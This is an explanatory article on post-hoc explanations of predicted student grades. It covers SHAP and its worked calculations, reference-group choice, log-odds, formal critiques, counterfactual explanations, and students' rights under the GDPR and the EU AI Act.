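# Explaining Predicted Grades to Students: SHAP and Other Post-hoc Methods, What Students Understand, and Whether They Study Differently

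## How a grade forecast reaches a student

Grade forecasting uses statistical and machine-learning models to estimate, before a course ends, what grade a student will get or how likely the student is to pass. Universities and online course providers build these models from existing records of students' marks in earlier courses and their activity in the learning management system, the website (such as Moodle or Canvas) where a course keeps its readings, quizzes and forums. Some institutions show the forecasts only to staff, who use them to decide which students to contact. Others show them to students by email or on a learning analytics dashboard, which displays data about study activity. The "predicted grades" that British schools send to universities are teachers' own judgements, not forecasts of this kind.

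A forecast alone gives a student little to work with, and developers increasingly add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a program computes after training without changing the model. The explanation usually consists of attributions, which are numbers showing how much each input raised or lowered the forecast. The most common method, SHAP, uses a calculation from game theory. An explanation is worth a student's attention only if the student understands the forecast well enough to act on it and the explanation changes how the student studies more than the forecast alone or ordinary advice would.

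### From activity log to screen

The steps are easiest to understand through a single student's case. *Individualized Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a tutorial for education researchers by Saqr and López-Pernas, gives one student's figures at almost every stage.

A forecast starts with a log of timestamped events, such as an account opening a page or posting a message. A developer condenses the log into features, the inputs to the model, with one row of numbers per student. The tutorial uses eleven features: how often each student viewed course pages, viewed lectures, read the forum and wrote in it; how regularly they did each of these; and their number of sessions, total time online and number of active days. Other systems add previous grades or demographic data. The features leave out much of how a student studies. Total time includes an hour when a page stayed open over lunch, and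 the log doesn't record an evening spent with a printed textbook.

Next, an algorithm trains the model by adjusting it until its outputs come close to the final grades of students who have already finished. A working system has to train on earlier cohorts, because current students have no final grades yet. The tutorial instead splits a single dataset at random, with 80% for training and 20% (57 students) for testing. This is easier than predicting grades for a later cohort, which may have a new lecturer or a rewritten exam. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Feedback and Intelligent Action Recommendations* (Afzaal, Nouri and colleagues, 2021) warns that models trained on previous courses can misjudge the current one for this reason. A forecast in week two rests on very little data, and one in the last week comes too late to use. The paper cites a 2018 study by Howard and others, which found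 that the best time to intervene was after five to six weeks.

The tutorial's model forecasts a final grade of 64.9 for one student in the test set. A separate program, the explainer, compares this with the base value, which is the average forecast over a reference group. Here the group is the 57 test students, and their average forecast is 68.5. The explainer divides the 3.6-point difference among the features, and each feature's share is its attribution. This student wrote in the forum 46 fewer times than average, which has an attribution of −2.8 points. Irregular forum writing contributes another −2.3, an above-average number of sessions adds 1.1, and the remaining eight features together add about 0.4.

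One of those eight is odd because the attribution for forum reading is positive even though the student read the forum 85 fewer times than average. Saqr and López-Pernas suggest that the average may be higher than the amount of reading needed to raise the prediction. The positive attribution may also be a by-product of the method used, Break Down, which adds features one at a time and can produce different attributions if the order changes. SHAP avoids this by averaging over the possible orders.

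Finally, someone decides whether the student sees "64.9", a band such as 60 to 70, or an amber light on screen, whether to list all eleven attributions or only the largest three, and what wording to use. The dashboard that Afzaal and colleagues built also has a forecast for each assignment and quiz, and it turns the explanation into recommended activities. Students therefore rarely see the explainer's full output, and an experiment on "explanations" in practice tests one selection and one wording.

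The attributions above are a local explanation because they concern one student's forecast. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all students, such as which features matter most on average, and it can be a poor guide to an individual student's forecast.

Some models need no explainer. For example, a course might predict grades with the rule "40 points, plus 0.3 times the previous grade, plus 2 for each quiz attempted". A student with a previous grade of 60 and five quizzes gets 40 + 18 + 10 = 68, and can check the sum. The tutorial's model is a support vector machine, which forecasts by comparing a student's features with those of many training students at once, so the student has no such sum to check. The reason to use such a model is that it may be more accurate, and a developer can test this on a given course by fitting both kinds of model and comparing their accuracy.

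### How sure the number is

Forecast error is the actual grade minus the forecast. Among the tutorial's 57 test students, it ranged from −21.7 to +13.1 points, with a mean of −1.4, so the forecasts were slightly too high on average. The two extremes are the worst cases, and the mean can be near zero even when individual errors are large, because positive and negative errors cancel out. A typical miss is usually summarized by the mean absolute error, which averages the errors after dropping their signs.

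Even so, if the forecast of 64.9 were off by as much as the most extreme errors, the student's final grade would be 43 or 78. The attributions account for a much smaller gap of 3.6 points. The tutorial prints them to three decimal places, with no margin of error, and they add up to the forecast even when it is badly wrong.

When a model predicts pass or fail, researchers tend to report its accuracy, the share of students it classifies correctly. In the studies that Afzaal and colleagues reviewed in 2021, accuracy ranged from 75% to 90%. These figures mean little without the pass rate. On a course that 85% of students pass, a model that predicts "pass" for everyone is 85% accurate but identifies none of the students who will fail.

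A probability needs a different check, called calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the students it gives a 70% chance of passing do pass. To test this, a developer groups past students by their predicted probability and counts how many in each group passed. If only 110 of 200 students with a 70% forecast passed, the true rate was 55%, and the same forecast would falsely reassure the next student. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a model that gives every student the course's overall pass rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling students apart. A model can also be well calibrated over the whole course but badly calibrated for a group such as part-time students if the training data includes few of them.

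### What a student may want to know

A student who opens the dashboard and finds a low forecast has several questions, and an attribution goes to only one of them directly.

| The student's question | What would answer it | Does an attribution? |
|---|---|---|
| What does this number mean, and how sure is it? | A plain definition of the outcome, the typical error, a calibration check | No |
| What data went in? | Every feature, with the student's own values and the date of the data | In part; a short display omits most features |
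| What moved the forecast? | The contribution of each feature, and the reference group | Yes |
| What can I still change? | A mark on the actionable features, with the deadlines | No |
| Would changing it help? | Evidence that the activity causes better grades | No |
| How do I dispute it? | A named person, and a way to correct records and reopen decisions | No, though it may expose a wrong record |

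The fourth and fifth questions cause the most trouble because an attribution seems to answer them but doesn't. An actionable feature is one the student can still change before the outcome is settled. Afzaal and colleagues complain that earlier attempts to explain performance mostly identified factors such as family support, marks in a previous degree and current grade average, which a student can't change mid-course. An explainer ranks features by how far they moved the forecast, so past grades may well top the list.

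Students can at least act on forum posts. The student with the forecast of 64.9 could write 46 more, and the forecast might rise, but the grade might not. Writing about the material may help people learn it, or students who are keeping up anyway may be more likely to have something to post, and the model fits both explanations equally well. Counterfactual explanations list small changes in the features that would turn a forecast of fail into a pass. They look more like advice, but they too describe changes that would alter the model's forecast and may not alter the grade.

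In the European Union, a student's legal rights to dispute a forecast depend on what the institution does with it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a forecast about an identifiable student is personal data, so the student can ask for a copy and have wrong records corrected. If a decision with legal or similarly significant effects rests solely on automated processing, the student can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, request human review and contest the result. A number on a dashboard is probably not such a decision. Article 86 of the AI Act of 2024 adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision, but only if the decision has significant effects and the system belongs to one of the Act's high-risk categories. One of those categories is the evaluation of learning outcomes.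 The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, interpret this category narrowly, including grading that counts towards a final result but excluding learning analytics that tracks engagement and supports study. On that reading, the category would probably cover a forecast that decides who may move up to the next course, but not one that serves only as a prompt to study. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define and govern these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so a student can hardly rely on the article before then. Systems already in service on that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, which may include public universities, must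 comply by 2 August 2030. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act prescribes SHAP or any other explanation method.

### From explanation to studying

Most designers expect explanations to work through self-regulated learning, in which students plan, monitor and adjust their own study. A student sets a goal, tracks progress towards it, notices a gap and responds by starting earlier, doing the practice quizzes or asking for help. A forecast is supposed to improve the monitoring, and an explanation is supposed to suggest where to adjust. Afzaal and colleagues base their dashboard on this theory and support it with John Hattie's 2008 synthesis of some 800 meta-analyses of what affects achievement. The synthesis is evidence about learning strategies, but it doesn't show whether a forecast with attributions gets students to use them. Afzaal and colleagues also report that online courses are hardest for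 students whose self-regulation is weak. These may be the same students who receive low forecasts, and a list of attributions still leaves them to do the planning themselves.

There are several steps between a student seeing a forecast and getting a grade, and researchers often measure one step but write as if they had measured another. The first step is understanding the forecast, which means being able to say what outcome it refers to, how often such forecasts are wrong, and which features influenced it. Researchers can test this with questions that have right answers. Asking students whether they found the explanation clear does not test understanding, because a tidy bar chart can leave a student confident but mistaken.

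More trust in a forecast is an improvement only if the forecast is reliable. Appropriate trust means relying on a forecast when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong, so a study measuring it has to include some wrong forecasts and check whether students notice. A rise in questionnaire trust scores after an explanation doesn't show whether students have become better at judging forecasts or have only been persuaded to trust them.

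Behaviour is what students do after seeing the forecast, such as starting assignments earlier or going to a tutor. Some of this is easy to record in logs, but the model uses the same logs to make its forecast. A student who learns that page views raise the forecast can open more pages, appear more engaged and get a better forecast without learning anything new. Intentions are even weaker evidence, because students may not act on them.

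Grades are the outcome students care about most and the hardest to shift measurably, because so much else affects them. Many courses have too few students for a trial to detect a small effect. A trial needs roughly 1,570 students in each of two groups to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting an average difference of a tenth of a standard deviation at a 5% significance threshold.

The choice of comparison group matters as much as the choice of outcome. If one group gets a dashboard with a forecast, attributions and recommended activities and the other gets nothing, a difference between them could come from any part of the dashboard, or just from being reminded of the course. To isolate the effect of the explanation, a trial needs a group that sees the same forecast without the explanation. To test whether the forecast was necessary, it needs another group that gets only general study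 advice, such as doing the quizzes, starting early and coming to office hours.

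## What a SHAP value says about one student

SHAP divides the gap between a student's forecast and the base value using a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 as a way for people to share what they earn together when each person's contribution depends on who else takes part. Each person gets the average of what they add. Several researchers later applied the rule to models, treating the features as the people and the forecast as the earnings. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought these methods together under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

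### Dividing thirteen points

Suppose a student has a forecast of 52 on a course where the average forecast is 65. The model uses three features: quizzes attempted (Q), active days (D) and prior grades (G). Let v(S) be the model's average forecast when only the features in the set S are known.

| Known features | none | Q | D | G | Q, D | Q, G | D, G | Q, D, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
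| v | 65 | 59 | 62 | 61 | 57 | 54 | 58 | 52 |

A program can add the features one at a time and record how far each one moves the forecast. If quizzes come first, they move it from 65 to 59, a change of −6. Active days then take it to 57 (−2) and prior grades to 52 (−5). If prior grades come first, they change the forecast by −4, and quizzes, coming second, change it by −7. Three features can be added in six orders, and there is no good reason to prefer one of them, so the Shapley value is a feature's average change over all six.

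| Order | Quizzes | Active days | Prior grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, D, G | −6 | −2 | −5 |
| Q, G, D | −6 | −2 | −5 |
| D, Q, G | −5 | −3 | −5 |
| D, G, Q | −6 | −3 | −4 |
| G, Q, D | −7 | −2 | −4 |
| G, D, Q | −6 | −3 | −4 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **−6** | **−2.5** | **−4.5** |

The three averages take the base value to the forecast: 65 − 6 − 2.5 − 4.5 = 52.

For a model with n features, the general formula for the SHAP value of feature i is

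φᵢ = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and s is the number of features in S. The last bracket is the change when feature i is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are four such sets for quizzes. The empty set and the set of both other features each have weight 1/3, and the two single-feature sets each have weight 1/6. The result is −6/3 − 5/6 − 7/6 − 6/3 = −6, as in the table.

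The −6 is therefore the average effect of the quiz data on the predicted grade, taken over all the orders in which this student's data could be given to the model. It doesn't measure how many marks the student lost by skipping quizzes.

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total has four properties, which *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) lists as follows:

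- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole gap, here −13.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same difference to every set get the same share.
- **Null player:** a feature that makes no difference to any set gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if a forecast is the sum of two others, say one for coursework and one for the exam, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee used a slightly different list. Its main addition is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more to every set, that feature's share must not fall. They also claimed that their list made symmetry redundant. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a counterexample, so the proof does need symmetry, but the formula and the numbers stay the same.

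### Where the values of v come from

The uniqueness proof assumes that v is already known for every set of features. A grade model doesn't supply all these values, because a model with three inputs can't run on only one of them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), a survey co-written by Lundberg and Lee, points out that someone must decide what it means for a feature to be absent before a model can be treated as a game.

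The usual method is to fill in the missing values from other students' records. To find v(Q), the program keeps this student's quiz count, takes the active days and prior grades of someone in the reference group, and runs the model on the combined record. It does this for everyone in the group and averages the forecasts. v(none) is the base value, because all three values come from the reference group, and v(QDG) is the student's own forecast, because none of them do.

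Each extra feature doubles the number of sets the program has to evaluate. The tutorial model described earlier has eleven features and a reference group of 57 students, so explaining one forecast exactly takes 2,048 sets and 116,736 runs of the model. That is feasible if the model is fast. With forty features there are more than a trillion sets, and the program needs a shortcut.

KernelSHAP is a shortcut that works with any model. It finds the sum, "base value plus a fixed amount for each known feature", that comes closest to the table of v. Lundberg and Lee proved that the best-fitting amounts are exactly the Shapley values if each set of s features has the weight (n − 1) / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s)), where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the sum to match both the base value and the forecast. With three features, the other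 six sets all have the same weight. For the invented student, the fitted sum gives 62.5 for active days alone, where the table has 62, and 60.5 for prior grades alone, where the table has 61. The sum is within half a point of the table for every set, and no other division of the 13 points has a smaller total squared error. With many features, KernelSHAP runs the model on only a sample of the sets, so its values are estimates and can change from one run to the next.

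TreeSHAP is faster but works only for models made of decision trees, which reach a forecast through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each path through a tree involves only a few features, so the program can account for all the sets of features together. Its running time grows with the number of trees and leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with each feature. When a question concerns an absent feature, the original version follows both branches and weights them by the share of training students who went each way. A later version, called interventional, fills in absent features with values from a reference group, as described above. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that the original version's results depend on how the trees are arranged as well as on what they forecast, so two models that make the same forecast for every student can still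 give different attributions. The interventional version was the software's default in 2023, and *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) has since made it faster by grouping reference records that follow the same pattern through a tree.

LIME, an older method, also approximates a complicated model with a simple sum. It makes many altered copies of the student's record, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model that gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Its coefficients are the attributions. The user has to choose what counts as close and how far to simplify, and Lundberg and Lee showed that with LIME's usual choices the attributions may not add up to the forecast or may break the consistency rule. SHAP explains the whole difference between the student's forecast and that of a reference group, while LIME describes how the model behaves near the student, so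 the two methods can rank the same student's features differently even when both calculations are correct.

### Compared with whom?

The formula from the previous section can illustrate the choice of reference group. It forecasts a grade as 40 points, plus 0.3 times the previous grade, plus 2 for each quiz attempted. In a model like this, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the student's value and the reference group's average. A student with a previous grade of 60 and five attempted quizzes has a forecast of 68. Here are three possible explanations of that forecast, using invented averages.

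| Reference group | Average previous grade | Average quizzes | Base value | SHAP: previous grade | SHAP: quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the course | 70 | 4 | 69 | −3 | +2 |
| Last year's top students | 75 | 8 | 78.5 | −4.5 | −6 |
| Students with the same previous grade | 60 | 3 | 64 | 0 | +4 |

Every row is correct and adds up to 68. Five quizzes count in the student's favour when compared with the whole course, but are the biggest shortfall when compared with last year's top students. A display that shows "quizzes: +2" without naming the comparison group is therefore incomplete.

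Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the person asking for an explanation should choose the comparison group. For example, if a student asks why a program gave an essay a B+, it is more useful to compare the essay with those that got an A− than with every essay submitted. Merrick and Taly tested the idea on a loan model that had rejected a borrower with a high income. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, income, credit score and debt ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants, these attributions rose to 0.02 or 0.03, for a predicted risk of 0.28. Changing the group altered the lower part of the list, but the number of recently opened accounts ranked first both times.

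Some developers instead compare each student with a single made-up record, such as all zeros or all averages. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that data in tables rarely has such a neutral starting point. In an example from Chen and colleagues that uses an all-zeros record, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 when men are coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model where men are coded as 1.

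*RelShap* (2026), on the other hand, finds that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect. But it compares the training data with the full dataset, which are two samples of much the same population. A developer can safely swap one for the other, but replacing the whole course with its top students changes who each student is compared with.

Even a well-chosen reference group can give a misleading SHAP value if it is small or varied, because the value is only an average over comparisons with its members. In a model of hourly bike rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had an average attribution of about 3 rentals on a forecast of 210. Yet the hour had the largest attribution in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual reference records. It raised the forecast in some and lowered it in others, so the effects mostly cancelled out. Many courses have fewer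 than 100 students, and with only 100 reference records, Merrick and Taly's estimate for the hour was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15.

### Impossible students and unused features

Borrowing values from other students creates records that no student could have. If the invented student has attempted twelve online quizzes and the program borrows active days from someone who never logged in, the model has to predict a grade for a student with twelve online quizzes and no days online. Its training data contained no such record, so its prediction is a guess, and that guess goes into the average. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that this is almost certain to happen when one feature is calculated from others, as "quizzes per active day" would be. They also cite Slack and colleagues,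 who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real people's records but behaved fairly on the artificial records that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations did not show the discrimination.

The program can instead borrow values only from students who match this one on the known features. To find v(Q), it averages over students who attempted the same number of quizzes. Researchers call this the conditional version. They call the version that borrows from all students the marginal or interventional version. The two versions give the same result only when the features are statistically independent.

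The conditional version avoids impossible students, but it can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Merrick and Taly show this with a toy model for hiring furniture movers, which accepts every man and rejects every woman. In their data, 90% of applicants are men and all the good lifters are men. The average score is therefore 0.9, and a man who lifts well scores 1, which leaves 0.1 to explain. Learning that an applicant lifts well reveals that he is a man, so it raises the expected score as much as learning his sex does. The conditional version therefore gives each feature 0.05, while the marginal version gives the whole 0.1 to sex, the only feature the model uses.

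Duplicate features cause another problem for the conditional version, as Kumar and colleagues prove. With only quizzes and prior grades from the earlier table, the forecast is 54, quizzes get −6.5 and prior grades get −4.5. If the dataset records quiz attempts twice, once in the gradebook and once in the activity log, and the explainer treats the copies as separate features, each copy gets about −3.2 and prior grades get −4.7. The forecast is still 54, but prior grades now rank first. Activity logs contain many near-duplicates, such as page views, sessions and time online.

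Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version in 2017, but KernelSHAP estimated it with the marginal version because few students match on several known features. The most common software now uses the marginal version. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general. A student who wants to know what the program used needs the marginal version. A university checking whether its model relies on a stand-in for a protected characteristic may learn more from the conditional version.

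### Log-odds are not percentages

The examples so far have used marks, which add up simply, but models that predict passing or failing often work in log-odds. The odds of passing are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance of passing has log-odds of 0, while higher chances have positive log-odds and lower chances have negative log-odds. SHAP software often reports its values in log-odds because boosted-tree models add up log-odds internally.

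The number of percentage points a SHAP value in log-odds adds or removes depends on the starting probability. A contribution of −0.8 takes one student from 40% to 23%, a fall of 17 points, and another from 10% to 4.8%, a fall of about 5. The effect is also small near the top of the scale. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), a drop from 4.5 to 2.8 in log-odds lowers the probability only from 98.9% to 94.3%. The same 1.7 drop from 0.85 would take a student from 70% to 30%.

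A student who reads "active days: −0.8" as a loss of 80 percentage points, or of 0.8 percentage points, is wrong, because the value is in log-odds. The developer cannot print the correct number of percentage points beside each bar, because that number depends on which other bars come first. Converting the base value to a probability does not generally give the reference group's average chance either. If the group consists of two students with chances of 50% and 98%, their average chance is 74%, but their average log-odds convert to 87.5%.

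*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in logistic regression, a simple model that also adds in log-odds. One more unit of a feature raises one borrower's risk from 10% to 36% and another's from 25% to 62.5%, though both receive the same coefficient as their explanation. In a study with 36 participants, skilled people couldn't reliably use the coefficients of small logistic models to work out what the models would predict. They did much better with a version that added directly in probabilities.

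A developer can calculate SHAP values for the probability itself, so that the bars add up in percentage points. The order of the features may change, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) found when it compared the two scales. Percentage points also hide some of the evidence about students whose predicted probability is near 0% or 100%. If good quiz results and good prior grades each make a pass almost certain, removing one barely changes the probability, and both look unimportant. This is probably less of a problem for students than having to read log-odds.

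### Formal critiques and replies

Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey 105 works in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They ask researchers to report, with their results, the reference data they used and how they handled absent features. Most specialists would accept this. The harder dispute is over whether people can learn what they want to know from SHAP values, even when a developer has reported everything.

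Kumar and colleagues think in general they don't. They call the choice between impossible records and unused features a catch-22, and they also object to both versions because Shapley values suit models that add their features together, but a model may multiply them. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero. A person with values of 1 and 10 has a forecast of 10, and SHAP gives each feature 5, just as it would if the values were 2 and 5.

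Chen and colleagues reply that the same dilemma arises in ordinary regression, which can split the credit between the coefficients of two correlated features almost arbitrarily and still predict equally well. They recommend keeping both versions and choosing between them according to purpose. This is a fair answer on correlated features, but it doesn't address the objection about multiplication.

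*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger result: someone who sees only an attribution may be unable to tell how the model would respond to a change in that feature. Suppose the invented student has attempted three quizzes. One model might give the same forecast for anything from three to six quizzes and reward only students who do ten. Another might add marks for every quiz from the fourth onwards. Both could give quizzes a SHAP value of −6, because that value depends largely on the model's forecasts for reference students who did far more quizzes.

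The theorem covers every method whose attributions add up to the gap and which treats each feature of a purely additive model separately. SHAP does both. If the model could be any of a rich enough class of functions, then for any two ways the prediction could respond to changes near the student's feature values, there are models that respond in those two ways but have identical attributions. A test based on the attribution alone therefore can't guarantee better results than random guessing. Linear models are an exception, because the sign of a feature's coefficient shows which way the prediction moves when that feature changes.

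A guarantee has to hold for the worst model in the class, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested SHAP on trained neural networks, ten for each of eight standard datasets. They checked how well SHAP values showed whether raising a feature would raise the output, and the results were close to guessing. On simple tabular data, LIME and other local methods sometimes did better. Because the experiment used neural networks, it doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about tree-based models. Their simple remedy is to change the feature's value and run the model again. To learn whether two more quizzes would raise the forecast, a program can enter five in place of three. This shows how the forecast would change, but not whether taking the quizzes would raise the student's grade.

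When features are strongly correlated, retraining can produce a model that predicts about as well but relies on a different one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can then be at once faithful to the model, stable across such models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. According to the paper, this is not a flaw in SHAP, which correctly computes the Shapley values of whichever model it is given. But a student might still see "sessions" top the list in one term and "page views" in the next, with no change in how they work.

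Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, the harshest critics, call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the forecast when held at the student's values. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents models where exact Shapley values give zero to a relevant feature or rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that there are yes-or-no functions with such misrankings for any number of variables.

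*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example, adapted here to marks. A model forecasts 60 for every student who has taken the mock exam. Among those who haven't, it forecasts 70 for students with good prior grades and 30 for students with poor ones. All four combinations are equally common, so the base value, which is the average forecast, is 55. For a student with good grades who took the mock, the forecast is 60, and taking the mock is enough to guarantee it. Yet SHAP gives the mock 0 and prior grades +5. The mock gets 0 because SHAP averages its contribution when it is added first (+5) and when it is added after prior grades (−5).

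Whether that is a mistake depends on the question being asked. Good grades raise the expected forecast from 55 to 65 for someone who knows nothing else about the student, and SHAP counts this. But a student who reads "mock exam: 0" as "the mock made no difference to my forecast" is wrong, since without it the forecast would have been 70. The proofs establish only that such models exist. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the question of how often trained models behave this way to later research.

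The same critics now want to keep Shapley's formula but change the game it is applied to. In *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) and the 2026 paper, v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the forecast and 0 if they don't. In the mock exam example, the mock then scores 1 and prior grades score 0. Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates these corrected scores. The scores would be awkward to show students, because they add up to 1 instead of to the gap in marks, and they are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the forecast. If the forecast is in marks, the developer also has to decide how small a change counts as no change.

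Létoffé and colleagues compared the two tools on eleven datasets, scoring the overlap between their top-five lists from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a set of iris flowers with only four features to rank, and it was below 0.5 on most of the larger datasets. The tools clearly measure different things, but the comparison didn't involve human readers, so it can't show which list would help a student more.

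## Why an attribution is not yet advice

The invented student with the forecast of 52 sees three SHAP values: −6 for quizzes, −4.5 for prior grades and −2.5 for active days. The pass mark is 55, so the obvious response is to do more quizzes. But that response depends on three separate claims:

- The student's quiz record lowered the forecast.
- Attempting more quizzes would raise the forecast.
- Attempting more quizzes would raise the grade.

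The SHAP value is evidence only that the quiz record lowered the forecast. Rerunning the model with more quizzes would test whether they raise the forecast, but not whether they raise the grade.

*When Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Cohausz, 2022) separates the same three questions and gives an example where each leads to different advice. Bob takes a course alongside three others. Two of them cover related material, so they improve his understanding but add to his workload. The third is unrelated and only adds work. A model given only the list of courses predicts that Bob will drop out. Attributions would probably show that all three courses contribute to this prediction, which suggests giving up all of them. The smallest change that reverses the prediction might be to give up one of the related courses. The best advice is to give up the unrelated course, but working that out requires knowing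 why the courses matter.

### A maths score of 87

Nagy and Molontay (2023), in *Interpretable Dropout Prediction*, used real records to forecast who would graduate from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics. They trained their model on 6,398 students who enrolled between 2013 and 2016 and tested it on 2,110 who enrolled in 2017. The features were school-leaving exam scores, school grades, language certificates, field of study, gender and the number of years between school and university. For a randomly chosen pair of one graduate and one dropout, the model gave the graduate the higher chance of graduating about 77% of the time.

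In one student's SHAP chart, the forecast equalled the base value, a 67% chance of graduating. A high score in an exam subject of the student's choice and an immediate start at university raised the forecast. A maths score of 87, a fairly low history score and being male lowered it by the same amount. Nagy and Molontay point out that the chart doesn't show whether 87 is too low or too high. They could tell only from a separate plot of every student's maths score against its SHAP value, which showed that higher scores go with higher forecasts. LIME's chart for the same student also didn't show whether the maths score was too low or too high.

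For history, scores from 80 to 100 raise the forecast, while scores below 80 or above 100 lower it. Scores can pass 100 because the researchers multiplied marks in advanced-level exams by 1.35. A student with 70 and a student with 110 could have the same negative attribution, but the first would need a higher score to improve the forecast and the second a lower one. Nagy and Molontay suspect that students who take advanced history have less time for maths, and students with more than 100 in history did have lower maths scores. If that is the reason, students would not improve their chances of graduating by learning less history.

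Other features are ones a student cannot change. For a student with a 27% predicted chance of graduating, one of the main negative features was a four-year gap between school and university. Being male also lowers the forecast. In fact, students cannot change any of the model's features once the degree has begun, because all of them describe the student at or before enrolment.

Nagy and Molontay recommend extra maths teaching for the student who scored 87. This may well be good advice, but the model doesn't show that it is. Extra teaching would not change the old exam score or its effect on the forecast. The advice works only if the score reflects a skill that teaching can still improve, and if improving that skill makes graduation more likely. Nagy and Molontay also advise against telling new students their chance of graduating, because the forecast could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.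 They would rather show students the attributions as feedback on skills to improve. Their survey asked students and staff about the charts but did not test whether such feedback works.

### Searching for a change

A counterfactual explanation deals with the claim that a change would raise the forecast. A program starts from the student's record, x, and looks for an altered record, x′, that makes this sum as small as possible:

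loss(f(x′), y′) + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model and y′ is the forecast the student wants. The loss penalizes missing that forecast, and d is the distance between the two records. Many versions also weight one of the terms to set how much change is worth making for a better forecast.

Suppose the invented student has attempted 4 of 20 quizzes, was active on 2 of the last 14 days and has a prior grade of 58. Raising the number of quizzes attempted to 8 gives a forecast of 54, which is still a fail. Raising active days to 4 as well gives 56. The table lists three other changes that might bring the forecast up to the pass mark.

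| Change | Forecast | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 quizzes | 54 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 8 quizzes and 4 active days | 56 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 12 quizzes | 55 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 9 active days | 55 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Prior grade of 65 | 55 | 1 | 0.02 |

A student who read the SHAP value of −6 as marks they could win back would expect to reach 58 by doing more quizzes. Doubling the number of quizzes adds only 2 marks to the forecast. The forecast would average 58 if this student's quiz count were replaced with other students' counts, but most of those students attempted far more than eight quizzes in this example.

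The program judges possible changes by several standards:

- **Validity:** the change has to produce the desired forecast. Eight quizzes alone do not.
- **Distance:** smaller changes are better. Quizzes and days have different units, so the table uses Gower distance, which divides each change by the feature's range and averages over all the features. For eight quizzes and four active days, that is (4/20 + 2/14 + 0)/3 = 0.11.
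- **Sparsity:** changing fewer features is better. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) separates this from distance, and the two can conflict. Twelve quizzes is the sparser change, but eight quizzes and four active days is the closer one.
- **Plausibility:** the altered record should look like that of a real student. Hardly anyone may have attempted twelve quizzes with only two recent active days.
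- **Actionability:** the student has to be able to make the change. The closest valid change in the table is a better prior grade, which is impossible.

*Show Me How* (2025) recommends letting the search change only actionable features. It also warns that a search can change these features in a senseless direction, for example by recommending that an overweight young patient exercise less to lower a predicted risk of diabetes. An unrestricted search on the Budapest model could likewise recommend a lower history score.

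Three changes in the table are both valid and possible. The best one depends on how the developer chooses to weigh distance against sparsity and on the student's own life. Someone with a job may find it easier to do eight more quizzes in two long sittings than to study on seven more days. Nagy and Molontay also mention that a search usually finds several answers and that it isn't clear which one to show.

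The pass mark also makes the result look more exact than it is. With a pass mark of 54, eight quizzes would have been enough. But forecasts can be wrong by far more than two marks, so a rise in the forecast from 54 to 56 is little evidence of whether a student will pass.

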